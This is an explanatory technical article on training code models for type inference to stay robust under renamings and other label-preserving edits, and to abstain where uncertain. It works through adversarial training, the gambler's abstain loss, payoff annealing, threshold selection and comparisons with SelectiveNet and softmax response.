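# Training code models to be robust on some inputs and to abstain on the rest

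## Why a harmless edit can change a code model's answer, and why abstaining might help

A code model is a neural network that takes a program and predicts something about it, such as a fitting name for a method, the location of a bug or the type of a variable. A model that is accurate on ordinary programs can still change its answer when somebody renames a variable, even though the program behaves the same. One remedy is to train the model on edited programs. Another is to let it abstain (give no answer) where it is uncertain. *Adversarial Robustness for Code* (Bielik and Vechev, 2020) combines the two, aiming for a model that answers where the edits don't change its answer and abstains on the rest.

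Bielik and Vechev tried this on type inference. JavaScript lets a programmer use a variable without declaring whether it holds text, a number or something else, and TypeScript, an extension of JavaScript, makes such declarations optional. Traditional tools infer the missing types with hand-written rules, while a learned model uses patterns from programs whose types are known. Their model chooses among nine labels: string (text), number, boolean, void, four labels for functions that return one of these, and a catch-all for every other type. A code editor would run such a model each time the programmer changes something, so predictions that change when a variable is renamed would annoy programmers daily.

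### One renamed variable

Their running example is a short JavaScript function:

```
(hex, radix) => {
  v = parseInt(hex.substring(1), radix);
  red = v >> 16;
}
```

The function takes a colour written as text, drops the first character, converts the rest to a number and shifts that number to get the red component. The operations show the types: `substring` is a method of text, so `hex` holds text, and `parseInt` returns a number. Twelve positions in the function need a type, counting each use of a variable, each constant and each operator. Each position gives a separate sample, which consists of the program and the one position whose label the model must predict. Real programs have many more positions. Bielik and Vechev's 3,000 programs yielded about 485,000 samples, or about 160 per program.

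In the example, the model scores each prediction between 0 and 1 and outputs only those that score at least 0.9. On the original function, it answers five of the twelve samples, all correctly, and abstains on the other seven. A programmer then renames `hex` to `color`, which changes the model's output even though every true type stays the same.

| Element | True type | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
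|---|---|---|---|
| parameter `hex` / `color` | string | abstains | number, 0.9 |
| `substring` | string | string, 0.9 | boolean, 0.9 |
| `v` (where it is assigned) | number | number, 1.0 | number, 0.4: abstains |
| `parseInt` | number | number, 1.0 | number, 0.6: abstains |
| `1` | number | number, 1.0 | number, 1.0 |
| `16` | number | number, 1.0 | number, 1.0 |

On the remaining six samples, the model abstains both before and after the renaming. After the renaming, two wrong answers clear the threshold and two right ones no longer do. The parameter is the worrying case, because the model had sensibly abstained and the new name led it to a confident mistake. The scores are probably illustrative, since *Robust Models for Source Code* (Bielik, 2020), the slides of a talk, shows the model labeling the same method call a number after the renaming, while the paper shows a boolean.

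Measurements from the same year show that the effect was common. In *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested three kinds of model that predict a Java method's name from its body: code2vec and code2seq, which work on paths through a program's syntax tree, and a graph neural network. They applied six rewrites that preserve a method's behaviour, one place at a time, to produce 2.8 million edited methods. Renaming a single variable changed 45% of code2vec's predictions, 48% of code2seq's and 33% of the graph neural network's. Swapping two statements that did not depend on each other changed 65% of code2vec's predictions. In one case code2vec correctly named a method `compareTo`, then called it `getCount` after the variable `other` was renamed `var0`.

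Those results date from 2020, but newer models have the same weakness. *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (2024) also studied type prediction, using large language models for code and testing Python as well as TypeScript. It started from types that a model had predicted correctly and applied edits that don't affect the type, such as renaming variables, until the model's output failed type checking. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) tested whether models could predict a program's output. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 were close to perfect on the original programs but highly sensitive to rewrites of the programs' structure. Renaming variables raised the accuracy of most of the openly available models on one of the two benchmarks, so names affect these models without always misleading them.

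### Which edits count, and what robustness means

A label-preserving edit changes the program but leaves the correct label unchanged. Bielik shows four on a shortened version of the snippet: renaming `hex` to `color`, replacing the constant 1 with 42, writing `radix + 0` for `radix`, and deleting the assignment to `v`. The renaming and the added zero also preserve the semantics (what the program does). Changing 1 to 42 makes the function cut the text at a different place, but every type in it stays the same. For type inference, the label-preserving edits therefore include all the semantics-preserving ones and many others. Which edits preserve the label depends on the task. For a model that has to predict the program's output, changing that constant would usually change the correct answer.

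Bielik and Vechev use the wider set because requiring unchanged behaviour would be needlessly strict for types. They judge the model by its worst case, so a sample counts as robust only if the model gives the correct label or abstains under every edit tried. Because abstaining is enough to pass, ten of the twelve samples in the snippet pass against the single edit from `hex` to `color`, although the model still answers only two of them.

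Adversarial training aims at this worst case. Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters so that the loss, a penalty that grows as the model puts less probability on the correct label, is small on average over the training samples. Adversarial training replaces each sample with its most damaging edited version:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\ \max_{\delta\subseteq\Delta(x)}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

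Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training samples, $x$ is a sample, and $y$ is its correct label. $\Delta(x)$ denotes the label-preserving edits available for $x$, $\delta$ is a sequence of them, and $x+\delta$ is the sample after those edits. $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ is the loss. The inner maximum picks the edits that raise the loss most, and the outer minimum sets the parameters so that the model does well even on those edits. For programs, the inner maximum cannot be computed exactly because there are too many possible edits, or even infinitely many (one can always insert another line of dead code), so a limited search is used instead. Researchers face the same limit when they measure robustness. A sample counts as robust if the search found no damaging edit, but an edit outside the search might still do damage.

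### Why programs are harder than pictures

Adversarial training comes from image recognition, where adding faint noise can make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. Bielik and Vechev report that the technique alone improved the robustness of code models slightly or not at all, which they attribute to the nature of programs.

Programs are highly structured and often hundreds of lines long, and the code models of the time typically used the whole program for every prediction. An edit anywhere could therefore disturb all the predictions. In the snippet, for example, renaming a variable inside one of the arguments to `parseInt` lowered the score for the function's type from 1.0 to 0.6, even though that type does not depend on the arguments.

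Edits to code are also discrete. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but nothing lies halfway between `hex` and `color`, and renaming a variable means replacing every use of it, or the program breaks. A single such change can alter many predictions and disrupts a model far more than a slight change to a pixel. Rabin and colleagues avoid the word "robustness" for their measurements partly because, in the neural network literature, it implies differences too small to perceive, which source code hardly allows.

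The last difficulty would exist even if nobody ever edited a program. Many properties of programs are undecidable, meaning no procedure can determine them correctly in every case, so hand-written analysers use approximations. A learned model may have less information than such an analyser. Bielik and Vechev took their correct labels from the TypeScript compiler, which used programmers' annotations, library specifications and all the files of a project, while the model receives one program at a time. If a function just returns its argument, its code does not determine the argument's type, and more training on the same kind of input will not provide the missing information.

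### Declining to answer

When a model can't determine the right label, it can abstain. Machine learning researchers call this selective prediction, or classification with a reject option. A selection function assigns each sample a certainty score, and the model answers if the score reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of unedited samples on which the model answers, and selective error is the share of wrong labels among its answers. On the original snippet, coverage is five out of twelve, or 42%, and selective error is zero. A model that abstains on everything also makes no errors, so an error rate means little without coverage.

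Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers the error if wrong answers tend to have lower scores than correct ones. In the snippet, a threshold of 0.95 would have removed both wrong answers on the renamed program, but also the correct answer for `substring` on the original. A threshold that works for one name may still fail for another, because the model might give a wrong answer with a score of 0.99.

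C. K. Chow studied character recognition with a reject option, which lets the system abstain, in 1957 and worked out the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a smaller loss $d$, his rule is to answer only when the most likely label has probability at least $1-d$.

Chow's rule relies on the probabilities being right. A neural network's label probabilities tend to be too high, and they can stay high on samples far from anything in the training data, so Bielik and Vechev do not use them directly as the certainty score. Instead, they add an "abstain" label, train the model with it, and derive the score from the probability the model gives that label.

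Bielik and Vechev argue that learning to abstain is easier than learning the correct label of every sample, which they consider infeasible for most practical tasks. A model that has to label everything must also fit samples whose type the code does not determine. For these, it can learn from little except incidental features such as a variable's name, which a harmless edit can change. A model that can abstain on these samples can be simpler, and Bielik and Vechev regard simplicity as important for robustness. The requirements are also weaker, because the model has to be both accurate and robust only on the samples it answers. On the others, it only has to avoid giving a wrong label when somebody edits the program.

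The argument is plausible, though Bielik and Vechev state the premise about difficulty without testing it separately. Measurements by Rabin and colleagues lend it some support. Their rewrites changed 2% to 9% of the graph network's correct predictions and 31% to 62% of its wrong ones. For code2vec, the ranges were 10% to 43% and 38% to 76%. Wrong predictions also far outnumbered correct ones, so most of the changes were to names that were already wrong. A model that had abstained on exactly the methods it got wrong would have avoided most of the changes without losing any correct answers.

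But it would have had to pick them out, and models don't do that reliably. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), who tested models on mathematics and science questions in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, describe modern language models as prone to overestimating their competence and attempting problems they cannot solve. Edits add another difficulty. In the snippet, the model declined to predict a type for `hex` but predicted that `color` was a number. Abstaining makes the task easier only if the decision to abstain withstands the same edits as the answers do, so Bielik and Vechev train the abstain label on edited programs, as they do the other labels.

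## Learning when to abstain

Bielik and Vechev add a tenth output, for abstaining, to the model's nine type labels. They also change the loss, but keep the rest of the network and the other training settings the same. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced both changes for image classifiers in *Deep Gamblers*.

For each sample, the network now produces ten probabilities that add up to 1. The selection function is one minus the abstain probability:

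$$g(x) = 1 - p_{\text{abstain}}(x)$$

If $g(x)$ reaches the threshold $h$, the model sets the abstain probability to zero, divides the other nine probabilities by $g(x)$ so that they add up to 1, and answers with the most probable type. For example, if the network gives string 0.72, number 0.12, abstain 0.15, and the other seven types a total of 0.01, then $g(x)$ is 0.85. With a threshold of 0.8, the model answers "string", which has a probability of about 0.85 after the division. With a threshold of 0.9, it abstains.

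The score would also be 0.85 if string and number had 0.42 each, because the score is the total for all labels except abstain. Whether training produces such a split depends on a constant in the loss.

### The loss as a bet

The usual loss for a classifier is $-\log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label $i$. The abstain loss is

$$\ell = -\log\left(p_i\,o + p_{\text{abstain}}\right)$$

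Liu and colleagues derive the formula from a horse race in which a gambler divides one unit of money among the horses and may keep some of it back. If horse $i$ wins, she receives $o$ times her stake $p_i$ on it and loses her other stakes. She ends the race with $p_i\,o + p_{\text{abstain}}$, where $p_{\text{abstain}}$ is the money she kept. Because her wealth multiplies from race to race, it grows fastest if she maximises the average logarithm of that amount. The loss is the negative of this logarithm, where each sample is a race, the types are the horses, and the abstain probability is the money she keeps.

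The loss is 0 if the gambler keeps everything, $-\log o$ if she stakes everything on the right type, and infinite if she stakes everything on a wrong type. When $o$ is greater than 1, $-\log o$ is negative. Some papers write the loss as $-\log(p_i + p_{\text{abstain}}/o)$, which differs only by the constant $\log o$ and so trains the network in the same way.

To find the best bet, suppose that among samples the model can't tell apart, one type is correct with probability $q$ and no other type is worth a stake. The model stakes $b$ on that type and keeps $1-b$. The average logarithm is then

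$$W(b) = q\,\log\big(1 + b(o-1)\big) + (1-q)\,\log(1-b)$$

At the maximum the derivative is zero, so

$$\frac{q(o-1)}{1+b(o-1)} = \frac{1-q}{1-b} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad b = \frac{qo-1}{o-1}$$

This is positive only if $q$ is greater than $1/o$. Below that point, the best choice is to keep everything. *Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* (2020), a follow-up on training with mislabelled data, proves both the formula and the cut-off.

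With $q = 0.95$ and $o = 1.5$, the product $qo$ is 1.425, so the best stake is 0.425/0.5 = 0.85 and the abstain probability is 0.15. The table gives the best stake for other payoffs, assuming the other eight types share the remaining probability evenly.

| Payoff $o$ | Bets only if $q$ exceeds | Stake at $q$ = 0.70 | Stake at $q$ = 0.95 | Stake at $q$ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
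| 3 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 1.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |

The cut-off is Chow's rule in another form. A payoff of $o$ corresponds to a rejection loss of $1 - 1/o$, so at a payoff of 1.5 the loss for abstaining is a third of the loss for a wrong answer. The threshold $h$ then makes the model stricter. With a payoff of 1.5 and a threshold of 0.9, the model answers only if $q$ is at least 0.967.

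A high payoff can also lead to the split between string and number. At a payoff of 3, if string is right 60% of the time and number 40%, the gambler does best to stake 0.6 and 0.4 and keep nothing, so the score is 1 even though the model's answer is wrong 40% of the time. This can't happen at payoffs of 2 or less, because the gambler could take an equal amount off both horses, keep it, and be at least as well off whichever horse won. A payoff close to 1 therefore makes the score much more trustworthy, but also makes training harder.

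### Bringing the payoff down to 1

At a payoff of exactly 1, the loss is $-\log(p_i + p_{\text{abstain}})$. The two probabilities add up to $1-w$, where $w$ is the total probability on wrong types, so the loss depends only on $w$. It is zero when $w = 0$, whether the model puts all the probability on the correct type, puts it all on the abstain label, or splits it between the two. Bielik and Vechev use this to show that a model with no wrong answers on the training set always exists, because a model can abstain on every sample.

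At a payoff of 1, the average logarithm for a type that is right with probability $q$ below 1 is $(1-q)\log(1-b)$, and any stake $b$ lowers it. Only types that are always right among similar samples can keep a stake, and even for them the loss is the same whether the model answers or abstains. Liu and colleagues prove that the gambler should never bet when the payoff is below 1 and should always bet everything when it exceeds the number of labels, and they treat only the range in between as meaningful. Bielik and Vechev use a payoff of 1, the lower end of that range, when the target accuracy is 100%.

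Where a network ends up on this edge depends on where it starts. If $z$ denotes the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities, the slopes of the loss at a payoff of 1 are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i} = -\,p_i\,\frac{w}{1-w}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_{\text{abstain}}} = -\,p_{\text{abstain}}\,\frac{w}{1-w}$$

Training raises the scores of the correct type and the abstain label in proportion to their current probabilities. If the correct type has probability 0.90 and the abstain label 0.05, the push towards the correct type is 18 times as strong. An untrained network gives all labels roughly equal probabilities, so the two pushes are about equal on any one sample. But every sample raises the score of the abstain label, while only samples whose type is string raise the score of string, so the network drifts towards abstaining on everything.

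Liu and colleagues saw this collapse at payoffs well above 1. When the payoff was below 6.3, their networks learned only to abstain on CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes. A likely reason is that an untrained network is right about one time in ten, while a payoff of 6.3 makes betting worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 16%. Recovery is difficult because the slopes vanish as the abstain probability approaches 1. Liu and colleagues avoided the collapse by training with the usual loss for the first 50 or 100 epochs (passes over the training data), then switching to the abstain loss with a fixed payoff.

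Bielik and Vechev instead lower the payoff gradually, which they call a form of annealing. They start at nine, the number of labels, where abstaining brings no advantage and the network learns much like an ordinary classifier. After some epochs they reduce the payoff step by step to 1, then train at 1 until the loss settles. The least certain samples move to the abstain label first. According to the formula, the best stake on a type that is right 70% of the time reaches zero at a payoff of 1.43, compared with 1.05 for 95% and 1.01 for 99%. By the time the payoff reaches 1, the samples that still have a stake have nearly all their probability on the correct type, and the slopes at that payoff keep it there.

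The payoff can probably fall too fast or too slowly. If it falls too fast, the network learns to abstain on samples that it would have learned to classify a few epochs later. If it falls too slowly, the network may memorise the labels of ambiguous samples, which then look certain. Experiments in *Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* show that networks learn the regular part of the data first and memorise mislabelled samples later. The paper replaces the shared schedule with a separate payoff for each sample, computed from the model's current probabilities, which falls towards 1 as the model settles on one label. On a set of handwritten digits with half the labels corrupted, this raised test accuracy to 98%, from 81% with a fixed payoff. The experiment measured resistance to wrong labels, not the quality of abstention, but it shows how much can depend on changing the payoff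 during training.

A payoff of 1 is too strict when the target accuracy is below 100%. If a user accepts 5% errors, a type that is right 97% of the time is worth predicting, yet at a payoff of 1 the best stake on it is zero. Bielik and Vechev instead lower the payoff as before but stop at $1+\epsilon$, just before the model abstains on everything. This payoff doesn't depend on the exact target, so they then adjust the threshold to meet it.

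### From target accuracy to threshold

The loss doesn't include the threshold $h$, which Bielik and Vechev choose after training so that the answered samples reach the target accuracy. Suppose ten samples have scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40, and the model mislabels the samples at 0.85, 0.60 and 0.40. For a target of 100%, the threshold has to lie above 0.85, and the model answers five samples. For a target of 85%, a threshold of 0.70 gives eight answers, seven of them right. Accuracy doesn't fall steadily as the threshold drops. It is 83% after six answers and 88% after eight, so a search that stopped when accuracy first fell below the 85% target would give three fewer answers than the target allows. With a target of 0, the model never abstains.

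A target of 100% is sensitive to single samples. One training sample with a wrong label and a score of 0.99 would push the threshold above 0.99, and the model would abstain on all the correct answers below it.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) includes an alternative rule, which is to accept an answer whenever the payoff times the largest label probability exceeds the abstain probability. The rule needs no calibration, but it doesn't let the user choose a particular accuracy.

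A threshold that allows no errors on the training set may still allow errors on new samples, because a network is usually more certain on samples it has trained on. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) measured a related gap in *SelectiveNet*. They used CIFAR-10 training images to set thresholds on ordinary confidence for a given coverage. A threshold meant for 75% coverage let through only 64% of new images, and the average miss over six coverage targets was 12 percentage points. They recommend choosing the threshold on held-out samples, as do Liu and colleagues, but Bielik and Vechev's algorithm takes only the training set and the target accuracy as inputs.

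Even so, the models' accuracy on new programs was close to the target. The test programs came from software projects not used for training or validation. With a target of 100%, test accuracy was 99.93% for the GNT, a graph transformer, and 99.80% for the GGNN, a gated graph neural network. Bielik and Vechev trace the remaining errors to code structures that were absent from the training programs and that their edits did not produce. More varied training programs or a wider set of edits might remove such errors, but raising the threshold on the same training set would not reliably do so.

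Stronger guarantees are possible if the target error rate is above zero. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) tests a procedure by Geifman and El-Yaniv that picks the threshold so that the error rate on new samples stays below a chosen limit with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%. The procedure assumes that new samples come from the same source as the calibration samples. No finite test can guarantee an error rate of zero, since a model that is wrong 0.3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of answering 1,000 independent samples without a mistake. Types within one program aren't independent, so 1,000 of them give weaker evidence than 1,000 independent samples would. A threshold chosen on unedited programs also guarantees nothing about edited ones, so the scheme needs adversarial training as well.

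### A threshold on ordinary confidence

A simpler method keeps the classifier unchanged and uses its largest label probability as the certainty score. Researchers call this softmax response, after the softmax function that turns raw scores into probabilities. It works on any trained classifier, and it has no payoff to tune and no risk of collapse.

Softmax response also performs well. Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 methods on 44 image and tabular datasets and found no clear winner, but softmax response and a variant that averages it over several networks had the lowest average errors. They divided each method's error on the answered samples by the error of always guessing the most common class. On tasks with two classes, this ratio fell from 0.49 to 0.36 for softmax response as coverage fell from 99% to 70%. For the abstain loss, which was one of the two worst methods on these tasks,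 it fell only from 0.62 to 0.56. On tasks with more classes, as in type inference, the abstain loss was neither among the two best methods nor among the two worst.

The formula for the best stake suggests that the abstain label gives a network little new information about which samples are uncertain. At payoffs up to 2, the stake is zero up to the cut-off and rises with $q$ after that, so ranking samples by stake or by the probability of the top type gives the same order. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that when they applied softmax response to a network trained with the abstain loss on handwritten digits, it rejected almost the same images as the abstain label did. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) includes a related proof by Rabanser and Papernot that rescaling scores without changing their order can't bring a classifier closer to the ideal one, which accepts samples in exact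 order of correctness.

Any advantage must therefore come from what the network learns in training, where the abstain loss lets it abstain on examples whose labels the input doesn't determine. *Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* trains a network on images of digits with 80% of the labels corrupted. With the usual loss, the network reached 100% accuracy on the corrupted training set but only 19% on clean test images. With the abstain loss, it fitted about 30% of the training labels and reached 76% on the test images.

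Applying a threshold after ordinary training doesn't change what the network has learned from variable names. This matters more for Bielik and Vechev, who want robustness, than for someone who only wants fewer errors on ordinary inputs. It favours the abstain loss, but their reported comparisons don't include a softmax threshold on an adversarially trained model, so the size of the benefit for code is unknown.

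### A separate selection head

SelectiveNet also learns to abstain during training, but it separates the decision to answer from the choice of label. The network has a shared body and three output layers, or heads. One predicts the label and another gives a selection score $g(x)$ between 0 and 1. The third, an auxiliary head $a(x)$, predicts the label as well, but only during training. Geifman and El-Yaniv minimise

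$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\left[\frac{\sum \ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)}{\sum g(x)} + \lambda\,\max(0,\;c-\bar g)^2\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum \ell(a(x),y)$$

Here $f$ is the prediction head, $N$ is the number of samples, and $\bar g$ is the average selection score, which measures coverage. The first term is the average loss with each sample weighted by its selection score, so the network can lower it by giving low scores to samples it gets wrong. The second term penalises the network if coverage falls below a target $c$. The last term trains the auxiliary head on every sample. Without it, the network would focus on part of the training set before learning useful general features, and would overfit to the wrong samples. Geifman and El-Yaniv set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and $\lambda$ to 32.

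They explain the idea with two students taking an exam that has ten questions, one for each course topic, of which they must answer five. The student who studies only the five easiest topics will probably do better than the one who studies all ten. The abstain loss uses the same idea, but a SelectiveNet user has to decide in advance what share of inputs the model should answer.

On CIFAR-10, both trained methods mostly made fewer errors than softmax response. The figures are error percentages on the answered images.

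| Coverage | Abstain loss | SelectiveNet | Softmax response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.12 | 6.79 | 6.79 |
| 95% | 3.49 | 4.16 | 4.55 |
| 80% | 0.66 | 0.86 | 1.05 |
| 70% | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

Liu and colleagues took the figures for the other two methods from Geifman and El-Yaniv's work and chose their own payoff by searching in steps of 0.2. Their network was already more accurate when it answered everything, which accounts for part of its lead. At 70% coverage, each method answers 7,000 test images, and the gap between SelectiveNet and the abstain loss is about eight images. In their larger comparison, Pugnana and colleagues found no consistent advantage for either method.

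Both methods also tended to abstain on rare classes. On seven two-class datasets where one class was much rarer, Pugnana and colleagues divided the rare class's share of the answered samples by its share of the whole dataset. At 70% coverage, the ratio was 0.41 for the abstain loss and 0.38 for SelectiveNet. These were the lowest of the 18 methods, though 11 of the 18 had ratios below 0.5. If a type is rare in the training programs, a model trained in either way may seldom predict it, even where the code determines it.

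One clear advantage of SelectiveNet is that its coverage penalty discourages the network from abstaining on everything, so no annealing is necessary. But the selection scores only weight the samples during training, so the network never leaves one out. *Gumbel-Softmax Selective Networks* (2022) tries to address this with yes-or-no selection. SelectiveNet also needs three heads, whereas the abstain loss needs one extra output. Both methods need tuning. *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (2020), which used both as baselines, had to search for their settings and thresholds on validation data.

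Geifman and El-Yaniv train a separate network for each coverage target, though a network also works fairly well at a coverage it wasn't trained for. One trained for 70% coverage and then adjusted to 90% had an error of 2.65%, compared with 2.43% for one trained for 90%. In type inference, nobody knows beforehand how many types the code determines. If the coverage target is too high, training pushes the model to answer samples it can't get right, and if it is too low, the model doesn't learn to answer as many as it could. The abstain loss lets Bielik and Vechev fix the accuracy instead and find out from training how many samples the model can answer.

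## Adversarial training when the model may abstain

Bielik and Vechev combine the abstain loss with adversarial training by putting it inside the maximum over label-preserving edits:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\ \max_{\delta\subseteq\Delta(x)}\ -\log\big(o\,p_y(x+\delta)+p_{\text{abstain}}(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here $p_y(x+\delta)$ is the probability of the correct label after the edits $\delta$, and $o$ is the payoff. With a payoff near 1, the loss for a sample is small only if the network puts nearly all its probability on the correct and abstain labels combined for every edited version. Ordinary adversarial training requires the correct label on every version, whereas the joint objective lets the model answer on one version and abstain on another.

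The call to `substring` in the colour function, whose type is string, can serve as an example. The probabilities below are invented.

| Version of the program | String | Abstain | Wrong types | Loss at $o=9$ | Loss at $o=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −2.05 | 0.05 |
| constant 1 becomes 42 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 | −1.21 | 0.05 |
| `hex` becomes `color` | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 1.90 |

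At both payoffs, the renamed version has the highest loss, so the next training step uses it. Once training has fixed that version, the version with 42 has the highest loss at a payoff of 9, because the network has moved most of its stake there to the abstain label. At a payoff of 1, the loss on the version with 42 is no higher than on the original, and the loss does not push the network to answer on it again.

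### Three families of edits

An edit can change any position in the program, not only the one whose type the model predicts. An edit that inserts or moves code also updates the predicted position so that the sample still refers to the same element. Bielik and Vechev distinguish three kinds of edit. Word substitutions change one word at one position, renamings change every use of a name together, and sequence substitutions can change the program's structure.

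| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| rename a variable | `v = parseInt(s); red = v >> 16` | `n = parseInt(s); red = n >> 16` |
| rename an object field | `obj.x` | `obj.y` |
| substitute a constant | `v >> 16` | `v >> 7` |
| add a parameter | `(hex, radix) => {...}` | `(hex, radix, k) => {...}` |
| add an argument | `parseInt(s, radix)` | `parseInt(s, radix, 3)` |
| wrap in a ternary | `v >> 16` | `((2 < 5) ? v : v) >> 16` |
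| wrap in an array access | `v >> 16` | `[v, 8][0] >> 16` |
| add dead code | `red = v >> 16;` | `if (false) { t = 0; } red = v >> 16;` |

A ternary picks one of two values depending on a condition, but here both values are `v`, so the condition has no effect. Bielik and Vechev generate the condition as a random expression over constants. The array access builds a list and immediately takes its first element. Adding a parameter preserves the label because the nine labels depend only on what a function returns.

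A constant must be replaced with one of the same type, since replacing 16 with a string would change the correct label. Edits that change the label are also possible, but they require working out the new label, for example by analysing or running the edited program. Bielik and Vechev consider this resource-intensive and prefer label-preserving edits wherever they exist.

Renamings and word substitutions don't change a program's structure, so a computer can apply them directly to the numeric arrays that the network takes as input. For structural edits, it has to convert the arrays back into programs, edit those and convert the results into arrays again. One round of edits over the whole training set takes 0.1 seconds for renamings or substitutions and 7 seconds for structural edits. With 20 edits per sample, editing would take about 2 seconds per epoch if all the edits were renamings and 140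 seconds if all were structural. Running the network on the edited programs takes additional time.

### Searching for a damaging edit

Bielik and Vechev describe three ways to search for the worst edit. They call the simplest one greedy search, although it samples edits at random. For each sample, it draws a number $t$ from a normal distribution with mean 0.1 and spread 0.4, then edits each position with probability $t$, so some samples are edited more heavily than others. Where a position allows several edits, it picks one at random. If 0.4 is the standard deviation, about 40% of the draws are negative and would leave the program unchanged, unless the implementation corrects for this.

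Random sampling works with every family of edits, but it spends much of its effort on positions that hardly matter. Gradient-guided search looks for the ones that do. The network represents the word at position $j$ as a vector $e_j$, and the slope of the loss with respect to that vector indicates how strongly the position affects the prediction:

$$a_j = \frac{\lVert \partial \ell/\partial e_j\rVert_1}{\sum_k \lVert \partial \ell/\partial e_k\rVert_1}$$

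The search then edits positions with probability proportional to $a_j$, plus a small constant so that every position has some chance. It can also use gradients to suggest which new word would raise the loss most. This works for single words and names. Bielik and Vechev consider its main limitation to be structural edits, where the new value is a piece of program rather than one word.

Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues partly get around that limitation in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (2020). They apply the structural edit first, leaving one name or text constant blank, and then use the gradient to choose what fills the blank. For dead code, the blank is the name of an unused variable. They tested this on networks that predict a method's name, using the F1 score, which combines how much of the predicted name is right with how much of the true name was predicted. On a network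 that reads the program as a sequence of words, wrapping the method in an error handler lowered F1 by 2.5 points with a random fill and by 9.4 points with a gradient fill. Renaming a parameter lowered it by 0.3 and 3.0 points, respectively.

The third method searches only positions that can affect the prediction. A graph neural network passes information along the edges of a graph built from the program, so an edit at a position with no path to the predicted element cannot change the prediction. Skipping these positions misses no successful edits and can save many attempts. Suppose that one position out of 200 is vulnerable and each attempt edits one random position. Twenty attempts find the vulnerable position about 10% of the time. If only ten positions can reach the prediction and the search is limited to those, twenty attempts find it about 88% of the time. This restriction helps little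 if the whole program is connected, and Bielik and Vechev have no equivalent for recurrent networks, which read a program as one sequence.

They chose random sampling with the reachability restriction, and used 20 edits per sample in each training epoch and 1,300 per sample in testing. If several of the 20 edits produce wrong labels, they train on all of those, not only the one with the highest loss. The edits change from epoch to epoch, so a sample can appear in up to 400 versions over 20 epochs.

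Ramakrishnan and colleagues criticise this search for greedily trying only a few candidates, and a weak search also overestimates robustness when used as a test. Random search still did fairly well as a training method in their own experiments. Under gradient attack on a Python dataset, the word-sequence network had an F1 of 16.2 after ordinary training, 29.8 after training with random fills and 32.2 after training with gradient fills. On a small Java dataset the scores were 23.3, 27.5 and 32.0, so random fills gave only about half the gain that gradient fills did.

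### Adversarial training without abstention

Before adding the abstain label, Bielik and Vechev measured how adversarial training affects models that always answer. An early version of their paper compares two LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that read a sequence step by step, and a graph transformer. One LSTM reads the program's words and the other reads the nodes of its syntax tree. The figures are percentages of test samples, and robustness means the label was correct under all 230 edits tried.

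| Network | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training | Robustness, ordinary training | Robustness, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM on words | 83.97 | 83.65 | 2.59 | 2.84 |
| LSTM on syntax tree | 88.00 | 88.40 | 4.18 | 5.35 |
| Graph transformer | 89.33 | 90.30 | 54.86 | 54.30 |

The conference version tested five networks: an LSTM, DeepTyper (a recurrent model that other researchers had built for type inference), a graph convolutional network (GCN), the GNT and the GGNN. Adversarial training raised their robustness by 0.2 to 7 points.

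Robustness is a worst-case measure over many attempts, so a model with 88% accuracy can have only 4% robustness even if few individual edits break it. If the 230 edits acted independently, a 1.3% chance of damage from each would be enough to cause this drop. A robust model has to withstand nearly all the edits, so a training method that removes half of the failures may barely change the score.

Bielik and Vechev's explanation is that every prediction depends on the whole program, so the network has to learn to ignore changes at hundreds of positions. Training with 20 random edits per epoch covers only a few of the possible combinations. The graph transformer fits this explanation, since it limits how far information travels and was about 50 points more robust than either LSTM before any adversarial training. Each element receives information only from parts of the graph within a certain number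 of steps, and the network learns to stop early, so that half of the elements take fewer than three steps. Extra edges between uses of the same variable shorten the relevant paths.

The comparison is suggestive, but a graph transformer and an LSTM differ in many other ways. More data doesn't explain the gap either. With ten times as many training programs (10,000), the graph transformer's accuracy rose to about 93% under both kinds of training. Its robustness was 54.4% after ordinary training and 56.9% after adversarial training.

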